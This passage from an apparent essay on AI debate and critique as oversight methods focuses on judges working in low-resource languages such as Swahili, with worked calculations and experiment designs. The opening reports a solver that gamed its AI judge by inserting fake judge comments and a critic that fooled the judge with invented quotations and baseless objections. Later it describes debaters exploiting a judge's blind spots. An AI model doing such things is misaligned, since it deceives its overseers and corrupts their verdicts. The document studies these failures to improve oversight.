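Without a critic, the solver soon learned to cheat by inserting comments written as if by the judge into its solutions. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, its accuracy rose and stayed up.

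The best accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model directly for right answers. The critic therefore closed

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%

of the gap. Two points is a modest gain, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues consider the stability more important. On questions without known answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

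Rebuttals helped more here than in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, letting the solver answer the critic made the verdicts more reliable. They saw no such benefit with the normal judge.

In early trials, however, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right, and the researchers had to limit it to 150 words. Facing the weakened judge, it invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which the study discusses, the solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with baseless objections.

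The researchers also trained the critic separately, using the true answers. It soon learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it made only slow progress when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth.

In a blog post about the result, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they tolerate the critic's behaviour because developers would discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. If the method works beyond maths, it could help the nurse by improving the answers she gets. But a critic trained this way would be a poor one to show her, because it has learned to find fault with right answers as well as wrong ones.

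## What a weaker language does to debate and critique

No published experiment appears to have tested debate or critique with judges who work in a low-resource language. The judges in the experiments described so far read English, so any case for or against debate in Swahili rests on inference. Research on multilingual AI judges also focuses mostly on higher-resource languages. Of the 33 papers on the subject that Doğruöz and colleagues surveyed, only eight drew at least half of their test languages from the low-resource group, even with class 3 counted as low-resource.

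Elasky and colleagues advise testing for a usable advantage before applying debate to a new kind of problem. A new language could change the critic's lead over the judge and how well the judge checks claims. It could also give both sides the same false beliefs or handicap the truthful side.

### The nearest experiments

Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, ran the same debates in the six official UN languages, all of them high-resource. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 debated 71 motions from a university debating championship, for a total of 426 debates of eight turns each. Every model kept its role in all six versions of a motion, so who argued what did not change with the language.

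Lai measured repetition. Software converted each argument into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared it with every earlier argument in the same debate. The score for a turn is

repetition = average, over the turn's arguments, of the similarity to the closest earlier argument.

Chinese debates scored about 0.05 higher than English ones with all three versions of the software. Arabic, Spanish, French and Russian debates scored above English with two versions and below it with the third, so the direction of the difference depended on the version used. The Chinese gap shrank from 0.047 to 0.009 when Lai translated the debates into English before scoring them, although a small difference remained after a further control for the effects of translation.

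Repetition matters for oversight because a debater who restates a point gives the judge nothing new to check. An AI judge tended to rate the more repetitive debates lower. When Lai told the models to add something new in each turn, repetition fell in every language, but the AI judge's ratings of engagement and final quality rose significantly only in English, not in Chinese. A fix that works in English may therefore help less in other languages. The motions had no right answers, though, so the experiment can't show whether the language affected a judge's chance of finding the truth.

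Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) used questions that have right answers in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*. Their 2,600 stories describe how people behave in 75 countries, and a model has to decide whether the behaviour fits local etiquette. Two open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, answer the question, comment on each other's answers, and answer again. If they still disagree, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model decides. This is closer to collaboration than to debate as defined here, since neither model has to defend a side.

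After debate, the final answers were more accurate than the single models' answers in 20 of 21 pairings. Llama 3 scored 63.7% alone and the smaller Gemma 2 scored 68.9%, while the two together, with the judge, reached 79.7%. But the judge scored 79.2% by itself, and debate matched that in only two of the 21 pairings. Debate brought small models closer to the level of a stronger judge but added almost nothing to what the judge could do alone, whereas oversight needs a method that improves the judge. Stating the relevant local rule in the prompt helped much more, raising the judge's own accuracy from 55.8% to 79.2%. Ki and colleagues varied the country in the story but not the judge's language, so their results are more relevant to local knowledge than to Swahili.

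*Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata, 2025) tested four models from 2024, including GPT-4o, with 8,400 prompts in seven languages, including Swahili and Nigerian Pidgin. Each prompt asked the model to write a debate between a "modern" expert and a "stereotyped" one, and to choose who would take each role from five broad groups of people. Random choice would put any one group in the stereotyped role 20% of the time. The models put Arabs in that role in at least 89% of the debates about terrorism and religion, and Africans in up to 77% of those about "backwardness". The bias was markedly stronger in the lower-resource languages.

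The prompts required the models to put somebody in the stereotyped role, so those percentages show which group a model associates with the role, not how often it would bring up the stereotype unasked. GPT-4 translated the prompts. Automatic checks confirmed that every prompt had the required parts, but only a sample was back-translated to test whether the meaning had survived. No judge read the debates to decide who was right.

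### The critic's lead over the judge

The first half of the usable advantage is the difference between the critic's ability and the judge's, and a weaker language can affect both. A critic that is worse at medicine in Swahili than in English will probably also detect fewer wrong Swahili answers. The nurse loses nothing by working in Swahili, so the critic's lead over her shrinks. On matters such as local brand names, it may never have had a lead.

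With an AI judge, the critic's lead over the judge could grow instead. Smaller models tend to lose more of their performance than large ones in low-resource languages. On Anthropic's translated exam, for example, the weakest model lost a much larger share of its English score in Yoruba than Claude Opus 4.1 did. If the ability to check answers follows the same pattern, a large critic will be further ahead of a small judge in Yoruba than in English. An experiment with AI judges might then find that debate helps more in low-resource languages, even if it helps the nurse less. This is an inference from exam scores, and exams don't test the ability to criticize answers.

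A hypothetical example shows how much the critic's accuracy matters. Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers, of which 300 are wrong. In English, the critic flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. In Swahili, it flags 50% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. The judge either rejects every flagged answer or checks each flag and reaches the right verdict 90% of the time. Either way, she accepts every unflagged answer.

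| What the judge does | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Follows the English critic | 60 | 70 | 130 |
| Follows the Swahili critic | 150 | 175 | 325 |
| Checks the English critic's flags | 84 | 7 | 91 |
| Checks the Swahili critic's flags | 165 | 18 | 183 |

A judge who follows the Swahili critic makes more mistakes than one who has no critic and accepts everything. The Swahili critic still catches half of the wrong answers, but it raises so many false alarms that fewer than half of its flags (150 of 325) are justified. In general, if *w* is the share of answers that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong answers that the critic flags and *f* the share of right answers that it flags, following the critic reduces the number of mistakes only when

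*w* × *h* > (1 − *w*) × *f*.

If 30% of the answers are wrong, *h* has to be more than 2.33 times *f*. The ratio is 8 for the English critic and 2 for the Swahili critic.

The condition also depends on how good the answers are. If the system is also worse in Swahili and gets half of its 1,000 answers wrong, following the same poor critic cuts the mistakes from 500 to 375. A critic can therefore be worth having in a low-resource language because the answers are so poor, but the judge is still far worse off than an English speaker.

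Counting mistakes also treats accepting a wrong dose and rejecting a right one as equally bad. The nurse would probably consider the first worse, since it may harm a child, while the second may lose her an hour. If accepting a wrong answer is more than about 1.2 times as bad as rejecting a right one, following the Swahili critic is better than accepting every answer. If it is more than 10.5 times as bad, following the critic without checking it is also better than checking it, because a judge who checks will sometimes dismiss a justified warning. However, a nurse who always follows the critic rejects about a third of answers and has to find the information elsewhere.

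### Whether the judge can check

Checking reduces the mistakes in the Swahili case from 325 to 183, so most of the benefit there comes from the judge. But 90% is a generous figure for the judge's accuracy. One AI judge in the study by Elasky and colleagues was right 88% of the time when the critic was right and 47% of the time when the critic was wrong. With the Swahili critic, a judge with those rates would make about 260 mistakes, a small improvement on 300, counting the wrong answers that the critic failed to flag.

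*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes two ways a person's check can fail. The check may pass a false claim even when the person performs it correctly, or the person may perform it incorrectly. In earlier formal work on debate, the verifier is an efficient algorithm that asks people for a few judgements. Here the person is the verifier, so the theory's guarantees depend on how often each kind of failure occurs, and anyone who applies the theory has to supply both rates.

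Suppose the critic objects that a dose exceeds the maximum on the leaflet. The leaflet may give only an adult maximum, in which case comparing the numbers would let a dangerous child's dose pass. Say this happens 5% of the time. The nurse may also misread the line, which might happen 5% of the time with a Swahili leaflet and 20% with an English one. A false claim then gets past her at most 10% of the time in Swahili and 25% in English. Three independent checks would reduce these figures to 0.1% and 1.6%. But someone who misunderstands an English word will probably misunderstand it again, so repeated checks would not be independent and would help less.

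A critique in Swahili thus helps the nurse only if she can also get and read the evidence it points to. She can easily check objections to the Swahili itself, such as that a unit is garbled or a verb reverses a warning. The evidence for most objections about pharmacology will be in English or unavailable in the clinic.

Some judges fail to check even in a language they read well. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* found that a central cause of mistakes was judges ending the debate too early, sometimes right after changing their minds, and suggests making them wait at least one more round. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) labelled the causes of human judges' mistakes and found that in 25 debates the judge had misread the text or overlooked key evidence.

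*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists limited attention and limited expertise among five bottlenecks in human supervision. Judges presumably need more attention to read a long debate in a second language, or in a first language they seldom read. If so, judges who read with difficulty may do better with a short critique than with a full debate, though nobody seems to have compared the two for such readers.

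### Errors that the two sides do not share

A critic can object only to mistakes it doesn't make itself. Two copies of one model are likely to share many factual errors in Swahili, so an obvious remedy is to use a critic from a different developer. The etiquette experiment, in which each of the smaller models was wrong on about a third of the stories, gives some idea of how well that might work. The table compares how often both models in a pair were wrong with how often that would happen if their errors were independent.

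| Pair | Both wrong (%) | Expected if errors were independent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 and EXAONE 3 | 12.5 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3 and Gemma 2 | 17.4 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3 and Aya 23 | 27.1 | 12.4 |

EXAONE, a Korean–English model, made errors that were almost unrelated to Llama's. Aya, trained on 23 languages, was wrong on many of the same stories as Llama. So a model from another developer may make different errors or mostly the same ones, and an experimenter can't predict which from multilingual training alone.

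Models' errors may well overlap more in Swahili, because developers have little Swahili text to choose from and have presumably trained their models on much of the same text. This is a guess, but an experimenter could easily test it by giving two models the same Swahili questions and counting how often both are wrong.

When a weak model and a strong one disagree, discussion can also spread the weak one's mistake. *SLMJury* (2026) tested groups of small AI judges that debated before giving a verdict. The best group scored 87.0%, compared with 89.6% for the best single judge. In the main comparison, the two groups that combined different kinds of model each scored below their strongest member.

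Debaters can also share assumptions that neither questions. Suppose an answer leaves out the exact dose in millilitres on the assumption that a rural mother couldn't measure it. If both debaters associate African villages with backwardness, as the 2024 models did in the experiment by Saeed and colleagues, neither may object. The nurse probably would, because she knows the mother. Her errors come from a different education and life than the models' errors do, so she is a more independent check than a second AI system.

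### A truthful side that argues well enough

When human judges get a debate wrong, it is often because the side with the right answer argued badly. Judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. The researchers attributed most of the mistakes in debates to the correct debater, mainly for choosing poor quotations. In 26 cases, the correct debater had failed to respond properly to the opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* found the same problem with skilled human debaters. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater could have used the evidence better.

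A weaker language could put the truthful debater at a disadvantage more often. To show that three spoonfuls a day is too much, the truthful debater needs a specific fact, such as how much of the drug is in a spoonful. The other debater can often rely on a plausible generality, such as the claim that children clear the drug quickly. If the model can recall the specific fact in English but not in Swahili, the truthful debater loses its best argument without any matching loss for the other side.

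On the other hand, lying convincingly also takes skill. Today's debaters may be as bad at defending a wrong dose in Swahili as the models in Son and colleagues' tests probably were at writing plausible wrong maths solutions. It isn't clear which effect is larger, and that could change as models improve. If a model learned to write persuasive Swahili before it learned more medicine in Swahili, its debates would help the nurse less than those of the clumsier model it replaced.

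Style can also influence a verdict when neither side has better evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI models debate four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals by making them longer, adding professional-sounding jargon, including logical fallacies, or rearranging the material so that an early impression would dominate. Each of 369 people, all fluent in English, read one debate and said who they thought was guilty.

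The rewriting shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (plausible range 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The estimates for the four methods ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own. The longer versions also contained an extra supporting reason, which may explain part of their effect. Ordinary differences in style may matter less, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six AI models towards the rewritten side and none away from it.

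For comparison, in the human experiments by Carro and colleagues, accuracy rose by about 10 points after a debate. If both results held in the same setting, a debater who argued the false side in the more effective style could cancel most of the benefit of debate.

The study can't show whether Swahili readers are more or less susceptible. A native speaker may see through pompous Swahili that a learner would admire. But the experiment points to a problem with using two different models to avoid shared errors. Unlike copies of one model, two different models may not write equally good Swahili, and the more fluent one could then win debates in which it is wrong. An experimenter could guard against this by having the models swap sides and counting how often each wins regardless of the answer it defends.

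### Mistakes that a judge makes every time

Some of a judge's mistakes are random. A tired nurse may misread a number on Monday and read it correctly on Tuesday. Others are systematic, meaning that the judge gets the same question wrong whenever it comes up. The post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes the human judge as a function

H: X → ΔY,

which takes a question from the set X and returns a probability for each possible answer in Y. If the right answer is the most probable one, asking enough times will reveal it. If a wrong answer is the most probable, asking again only makes the mistake look more certain. The post assumes that people are systematically wrong on at most a small share of questions, without anyone knowing which ones, and sketches a form of debate that could tolerate this.

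A judge's weakness in a language is likely to cause systematic mistakes. Swahili speakers count the hours from about six in the morning, so *saa mbili*, literally "hour two", means eight o'clock. If an AI judge hasn't learned this, it and all its copies will misread the time of a dose in every debate that mentions one.

Such mistakes are more dangerous in a debate than in direct judging because the debaters influence what the judge has to decide. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots. Suppose a judge is systematically wrong about 5% of the small questions on which a debate could turn. If the debate ends on one of them at random, the judge goes wrong 5% of the time. But if the dishonest side can choose among 20 questions, the chance that at least one lies in a blind spot is

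1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

With blind spots on 15% of the questions, the chance is 96%. These figures are a worst case, because they assume that the blind spots are scattered at random, that the dishonest side can find them, and that the honest side can't move the argument elsewhere. Even so, they show why a judge's average accuracy in Swahili could make it look much safer to train debaters against that judge than it is. The debaters don't need to know about the blind spots, because training that rewards winning arguments will favour those that happen to exploit a blind spot.

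Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. They help when jurors make different mistakes, but they can amplify a mistake that most jurors share. For example, two juries might both have jurors who are each wrong 20% of the time. In the first jury, the jurors' errors are independent. In the second, half of each juror's errors come from a misunderstanding that all the jurors share, and the rest are independent.

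| Size of jury | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 7 | 3.3% | 10.4% |

If jurors share a misunderstanding, adding more jurors cannot bring the error rate below 10%. For example, if an AI judge misreads *saa mbili*, seven copies of that judge will all misread it.

Carro and colleagues summarise a 2026 theoretical paper by Voudouris and colleagues that makes the same argument in more detail. Some of Carro and colleagues' own results fit the argument. When they enlarged panels of identical AI judges from three to seven, accuracy did not improve significantly under any method of reaching a verdict. Only panels that mixed different models gained from discussion.

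Debate can also strengthen a judge's false belief. Carro and colleagues told AI judges to hold a mistaken view and found that, after debate, accuracy fell from 13% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 17% to 6% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 4% to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Debate might affect a real misreading of Swahili differently from these planted beliefs. If the effect were the same as for Claude and GPT-5.2, debate would make the judge less accurate on the questions where she most needed help.

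For Swahili, the theory suggests choosing jurors who are likely to misunderstand different things. A nurse who works in Swahili, a pharmacist who trained in English and an AI judge would probably share fewer errors than three nurses from the same college. But qualified people are scarce, so it may be easier to test judges for these errors directly. Experimenters could collect words and customs that models commonly get wrong, such as how Swahili speakers count the hours of the day, and test each judge on them first.

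### A direct test

In a small first test, Swahili-speaking pharmacists could select 100 wrong and 100 right Swahili answers, and the critic would flag the ones it thinks are wrong. This would measure the share of each group it flags to within about 10 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a critic that flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones from a critic that flags 50% and 25%. The intended judges would classify the same answers without help, to show whether the critic is more accurate than they are. To test whether the judges check the critic's claims, the experimenters could attach false criticisms to some of the right answers and count how many of those answers the judges then reject.

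If the critic passes, the main experiment would vary language and protocol independently. Nurses who read both Swahili and English would judge medical answers that the pharmacists had already marked as right or wrong. The experiment would randomly assign each nurse to one of the two languages, and to see either the answer alone or the answer with a debate. The nurses would be bilingual because comparing Kenyan nurses reading Swahili with British nurses reading English would mix the effect of language with differences in training. Nurses who read only Swahili would need a separate study.

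Suppose the four groups, or cells, had these accuracies:

| | Answer alone | With debate | Benefit of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55% | 67% | 12 points |
| Swahili | 58% | 60% | 2 points |

The result of interest is the difference between the two benefits, here 10 points. It combines four measured accuracies, and each adds its own sampling error, so the experiment has to be large. If accuracy in every cell is near *p* and the difference to detect is *d*, the number of judgements per cell is roughly

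*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*².

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With *p* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.1, *n* is about 750, or 3,000 judgements in all. Testing only whether debate raises accuracy by 10 points within Swahili would take about 375 judgements in each of two groups, or 750 in all, but it wouldn't show whether Swahili readers benefit less than English readers.

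An experiment the size of earlier ones would miss such a difference. Carro and colleagues were looking for a much larger effect, so they calculated that they needed at least 20 people per cell, and they recruited 507 in total. With about 90 people per cell, the Swahili–English experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 29 points or more. Asking each nurse for a verdict before and after the debate, as Carro and colleagues did with their participants, would make the test more sensitive, although the first verdict might influence the second.

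The formula also assumes that the judgements are independent, but verdicts from the same nurse may be correlated. If each nurse judges ten answers and her verdicts have a correlation of 0.1, the experiment needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many judgements, or about 1,430 per cell. That would take about 570 nurses in all, compared with 3,000 if each judged one answer. The verdicts would cost around $52,000 at the $9.17 per answer that the Rwandan doctors received. AI judges are cheaper, but 3,000 verdicts on the same 50 questions would not be independent either, so the experimenters would still need many different questions.

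The experimenters should report accepted wrong answers separately from rejected right ones, since the nurse cares more about wrong answers being accepted. If half the answers are wrong, detecting a 10-point difference in how often they are accepted would take roughly twice as many judgements. The experimenters could also add a group that reads translated debates, to separate the effect of how well the models argue in Swahili from that of reading Swahili.

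Even a large experiment of this kind would measure only how debate performs on average. Carro and colleagues point out that their debaters argued for fixed statements, while Voudouris and colleagues are concerned with the worst claims a dishonest debater could choose. A harder version would let the debaters practise on Swahili readers first. For each wrong answer, the experimenters could generate 50 arguments, find which most often convince a separate group of nurses, and use those in the main test.

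## Translation and the choice of language

If models argue worse in Swahili than in English, one remedy is to let them argue in English and translate the debate. This arrangement, called an English pivot, lets the debaters use facts they can recall only in English. But it also adds translations, and a nurse who reads only Swahili can't check them against the English.

### Where errors enter

Suppose the nurse asks how much syrup to give a wheezing child, and two AI systems debate the answer.

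If the whole debate is in Swahili, errors enter when a debater gets a fact wrong or words it badly. The opponent can correct the fact if it has the right one, and the nurse can notice a garbled unit or a wrong brand name. If neither debater has the right fact, probably nobody will notice that it is missing.

An English debate with a translated transcript takes four steps:

1. A translation model puts the nurse's question into English.
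2. The debaters argue in English.
3. The translation model puts the transcript into Swahili.
4. The nurse reads the Swahili transcript and picks a winner.

The arguments should be better, but errors can now enter at steps 1 and 3. If step 1 turns the wheeze into a cough, both debaters will argue about a cough, because neither has seen the original question. At step 3, the model might translate "teaspoon" throughout as *kijiko*, which can mean any spoon. Both doses are then unclear, but the debate looks normal because the two sides still disagree about whether to give it two or three times a day. Neither side has reason to dispute an error that affects both their arguments, and the debaters never see the Swahili text, so only the nurse might ask which spoon they mean.

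A bilingual judge can read the English debate directly, which removes step 3, and can compare the English question with the original. Her misreadings of English then replace the translation model's errors, and nobody is there to notice them. A bilingual AI critic could instead compare the English and Swahili transcripts and report differences to a nurse who reads only Swahili. The nurse can't check what the critic reports about the English, and if the critic is a copy of the translation model, it will probably accept the same mistakes.

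Whether a translated debate beats a Swahili one depends on how often the deciding point survives translation. Let E be the judge's accuracy after an English debate that she fully understands, S her accuracy after a Swahili debate, and *t* the share of debates in which the deciding point survives. If she guesses between two answers in the rest, the translated debate is better when

*t* × E + (1 − *t*) × 0.5 > S, or *t* > (S − 0.5) ÷ (E − 0.5).

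If E is 67% and S is 60%, *t* has to be above 59%. But mistranslations can also lead the judge to the wrong answer. If she is right only 30% of the time after a mistranslation, *t* has to be above 81%.

### English, Kazakh and Mongolian

The simplest way to pivot through English, without debate, is to instruct a model to translate a question into English, answer it there and translate the answer back. *Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) compared this method with answering directly. It tested eight models on 50 questions about facts, reasoning, technical terms, and Kazakh and Mongolian culture. People had written each question in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers for accuracy, fluency and completeness using an answer sheet. The table shows scores as a percentage of the maximum.

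| Models | English | Kazakh, direct | Kazakh, pivot | Mongolian, direct | Mongolian, pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five trained mainly on English | 92.2 | 88.2 | 87.1 | 87.3 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.2 | 79.2 | 81.3 | 75.3 | 79.7 |
| Aya Expanse | 82.3 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| All eight | 90.7 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 74.0 | 74.6 |

The study's main result is a gap of 13.8 points between English and Kazakh and one of 16.7 points between English and Mongolian. More than half of each gap comes from Aya Expanse, which often wrote Kyrgyz instead of Kazakh. Without it, the gaps are about 6 and 8 points.

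The pivot raised scores for Qwen3 and DeepSeek by 2.2 points in Kazakh and 4.3 in Mongolian. It slightly lowered scores for the five models trained mainly on English, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Beibitkhan suggests that these models already work through English internally.

All these differences are small for a test of this size. Each model answered each question once per condition, so a gain of 2.2 points across two models could come from two or three better answers out of 100. The pivot also shortened the average answer from 128 words to 79 in Kazakh and from 143 to 86 in Mongolian. Completeness scores hardly changed, but a shorter answer might leave out a warning that a nurse needs.

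### How good the translations are

Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) ran a stronger test of translation in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*. They had models translate 200 English texts through chains of four languages and back into English. An AI judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, compared the result with the original, deducting 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A text passed if it scored at least 80. The judge only had to compare two English texts, so the test didn't depend on its knowledge of the other languages. The table shows the percentage of texts that passed.

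| Model | High-resource chains | Swahili, Arabic, Hausa, Amharic | Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish, Guarani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0 | 78.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.0 | 60.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 89.5 | 41.0 | 15.0 |
| GLM-5 | 89.8 | 30.5 | 7.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Each text went through five translations. If each translation was equally likely to spoil the text, Gemini's 78.5% on the African chain would mean that about 95% of texts survive each step. That is well above both break-even values for *t*, so a translated transcript looks promising in Swahili, at least with the best translation model. For Gemma on the South American chain, the figure is about 53%, below both values. These are rough estimates, because small errors can add up along a chain, and Swahili may cause fewer failures than Hausa or Amharic. The test didn't include the strongest models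 of late 2026, which may do better.

Informal texts passed least often, at 31% across all the models and chains, compared with 53% for texts overall. A mother's description of her child's illness, repeated in the nurse's question, is closer to informal speech than to a leaflet.

Translation quality also depends on direction. In human ratings for *Omnilingual MT* (2026), the strongest existing system averaged 2.69 when translating from low-resource into higher-resource languages and only 1.61 in the other direction. The study counts a language as low-resource if it has fewer than a million sentences of parallel text. Its new models narrowed the gap, averaging 3.26 and 2.99 respectively. The nurse's question is translated in the easier direction and the transcript in the harder one, which is an argument for a bilingual judge.

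Results for medical leaflets look much better. In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026), four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, translated 22 documents into eight languages and back into English. Two of the languages, Tagalog and Haitian Creole, were classed as low-resource because each makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl. Software scored how close the back-translated English was in meaning to the original. The average score was 0.952 for the low-resource languages and 0.948 for the high-resource ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

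Formal leaflets are easier to translate than slang, and two translations distort the text less than five. The similarity score may also be too lenient, because changing "twice" to "three times" in a long document would probably barely lower it. No human raters checked the translations. On a different automatic measure, the low-resource translations were significantly further from professional ones.

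Automatic scores have other weaknesses. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from Cohere, warns that the established measures xCOMET and MetricX no longer follow human ratings well. *IndicQE-APE* (2026) tested scores that need no reference translation on Indian languages. The score that best ranked translations within a language tended to overrate languages whose translations were worse overall. A clinic that set a safe cutoff for Hindi could therefore accept bad translations in another language.

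### Readers who know only one language

A nurse with a translated transcript is reading a translation into her own language. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar situation in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, with 452 visitors to a museum in Washington. Each visitor saw four short Spanish messages with English translations, two of which were faulty, and chose which of two pictures matched each message. People who knew Spanish well rated the faulty translations lower. People who knew some Spanish noticed faults only when the English was awkward, and those who knew none did not rate even the awkward translations significantly lower. When an error pointed to the wrong picture, people in the last two groups chose less accurately, but the errors had no significant effect on people's confidence. People without Spanish often relied on a translation because they had no strategy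 for assessing it, even when they didn't assume it was right.

Back-translation gives such readers something to compare. A second system translates the text back into the original language, and a person who reads only that language looks for differences. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, turn the comparison into questions. Suppose an English instruction says "one teaspoon twice a day for five days". The method works as follows:

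1. An AI model extracts the facts from the instruction and writes questions about them, such as "How often?" and "For how long?"
2. It answers them from the original, giving "twice a day" and "five days".
3. It answers them again from the back-translation, giving "twice a day" and "fifteen days".
4. The reader sees that the second pair of answers differs.

The average similarity between the paired answers can also be used as a score. Across five languages, including Tagalog, this score was 0.82 for translations with planted spelling mistakes and 0.50 for translations whose meaning the researchers had changed.

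The method assumes that back-translation may add errors but rarely hides them. This assumption may fail when both systems share a misunderstanding. If one model translates "two o'clock" as *saa mbili*, which means eight o'clock, and another makes the same mistake in reverse, the English comes back as "two o'clock" and every answer matches. In the study of medical leaflets, back-translating with a different model hardly changed the average score, but an average can't rule out individual errors that models share.

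The closest human test of critique across a language barrier is *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), by the same researchers. Ki, Duh and Carpuat asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 advice were safe to share with a neighbour. Half of the translations were safe. Participants decided once without help and again with one of four aids. The table gives percentages of decisions.

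| Aid | Right with the aid | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors in the Spanish | 64.7 | 10.0 | 25.6 |
| Written explanation by an AI model | 69.3 | 13.3 | 18.1 |
| Back-translation | 71.6 | 7.2 | 21.1 |
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5 | 7.8 | 15.3 |

Every aid except the highlights significantly improved accuracy. The AI explanation is the most like a critique, and it most often led people to abandon correct decisions. Participants still rated it as helpful as the question table. They couldn't check the explanation's claims about the Spanish, but with the table they could compare two English answers themselves. This supports the idea that a critique helps most when the judge can test its claims. However, the explanations came from Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, and a current one might make fewer mistakes. People were also generally better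 at recognising good translations than bad ones, and failing to recognise a bad translation is the error that could harm a child.

In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023), physicians decided whether to show patients machine-translated discharge instructions. Automatic quality scores helped them judge when to rely on a translation, but back-translation helped them find more of the clinically harmful errors.

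These aids suit the first step of an English pivot. The nurse could read a Swahili back-translation of her question and see that "wheeze" had become "cough". They suit the transcript less well, because its back-translation would be in English. Ki and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the aids with people who read only the language of the translation.

An alternative is to ask the reader what she understood. In *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026), 174 English speakers recorded requests, which speech translation systems put into Portuguese. Portuguese speakers answered questions about the translated messages, and bilingual people graded the answers. The share of correct answers predicted the senders' usability ratings better than standard quality scores did. After seeing these results, the senders, who knew no Portuguese, lowered their ratings by 0.2 to 0.4 points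 on a five-point scale. Only about half of the exchanges were usable, even though Portuguese is a high-resource language. A debate could include the same check. Before giving her verdict, the nurse would say what dose each side recommends and which spoon to measure it with. Software could compare her answers with the English transcript, but it would need to understand her Swahili.

### How bilingual a judge has to be

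*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) tested how useful partial knowledge of a language is. Its 45 participants heard French passages, read English machine translations, and chose which sentences to have professionally translated. An AI model then used the resulting text to answer a question. Participants earned points for right answers and paid for each professional translation.

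Fluent French speakers averaged 57 points, intermediate speakers 41 and basic speakers 39. Intermediate speakers improved fastest with practice, while basic speakers requested more and more sentences. Highlighting likely errors raised accuracy from 65% to 70% but cut the average score from 47 to 39, because people often sent off whatever the software had highlighted. Each combination of fluency and type of help had only four to seven people, so the details are uncertain. A nurse with basic English may similarly learn little from comparing an English debate with its Swahili translation.

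Even fluent bilinguals can disagree about the quality of a translation. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that human annotators agreed much less when they had to mark specific errors and when one of the languages was low-resource. On some tasks, AI models agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other, but that is a low standard if people seldom agree.

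### Disagreement between languages as a warning

Asking the same question in two languages can reveal errors that neither answer shows alone. The imaginary model from the earlier example answers 100 questions in both English and Swahili. It gets 50 wrong in Swahili, but answers 35 of those correctly in English. If the nurse rejects every Swahili answer that differs from the English one, she catches at least 35 wrong answers and loses 5 right ones whose English versions are wrong. In the worst case, the other 15 wrong answers match their English versions, so 15 of the 60 answers she accepts (25%) are wrong, compared with 50% if she accepts everything.

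In this example, she would do even better by taking the English answer each time, since it is right in 35 of those 40 disagreements. The warning is more useful on questions where neither language is reliably better, such as those that mix pharmacology with local brands. The software that compares the answers must also translate correctly, or it will report false disagreements and miss real ones.

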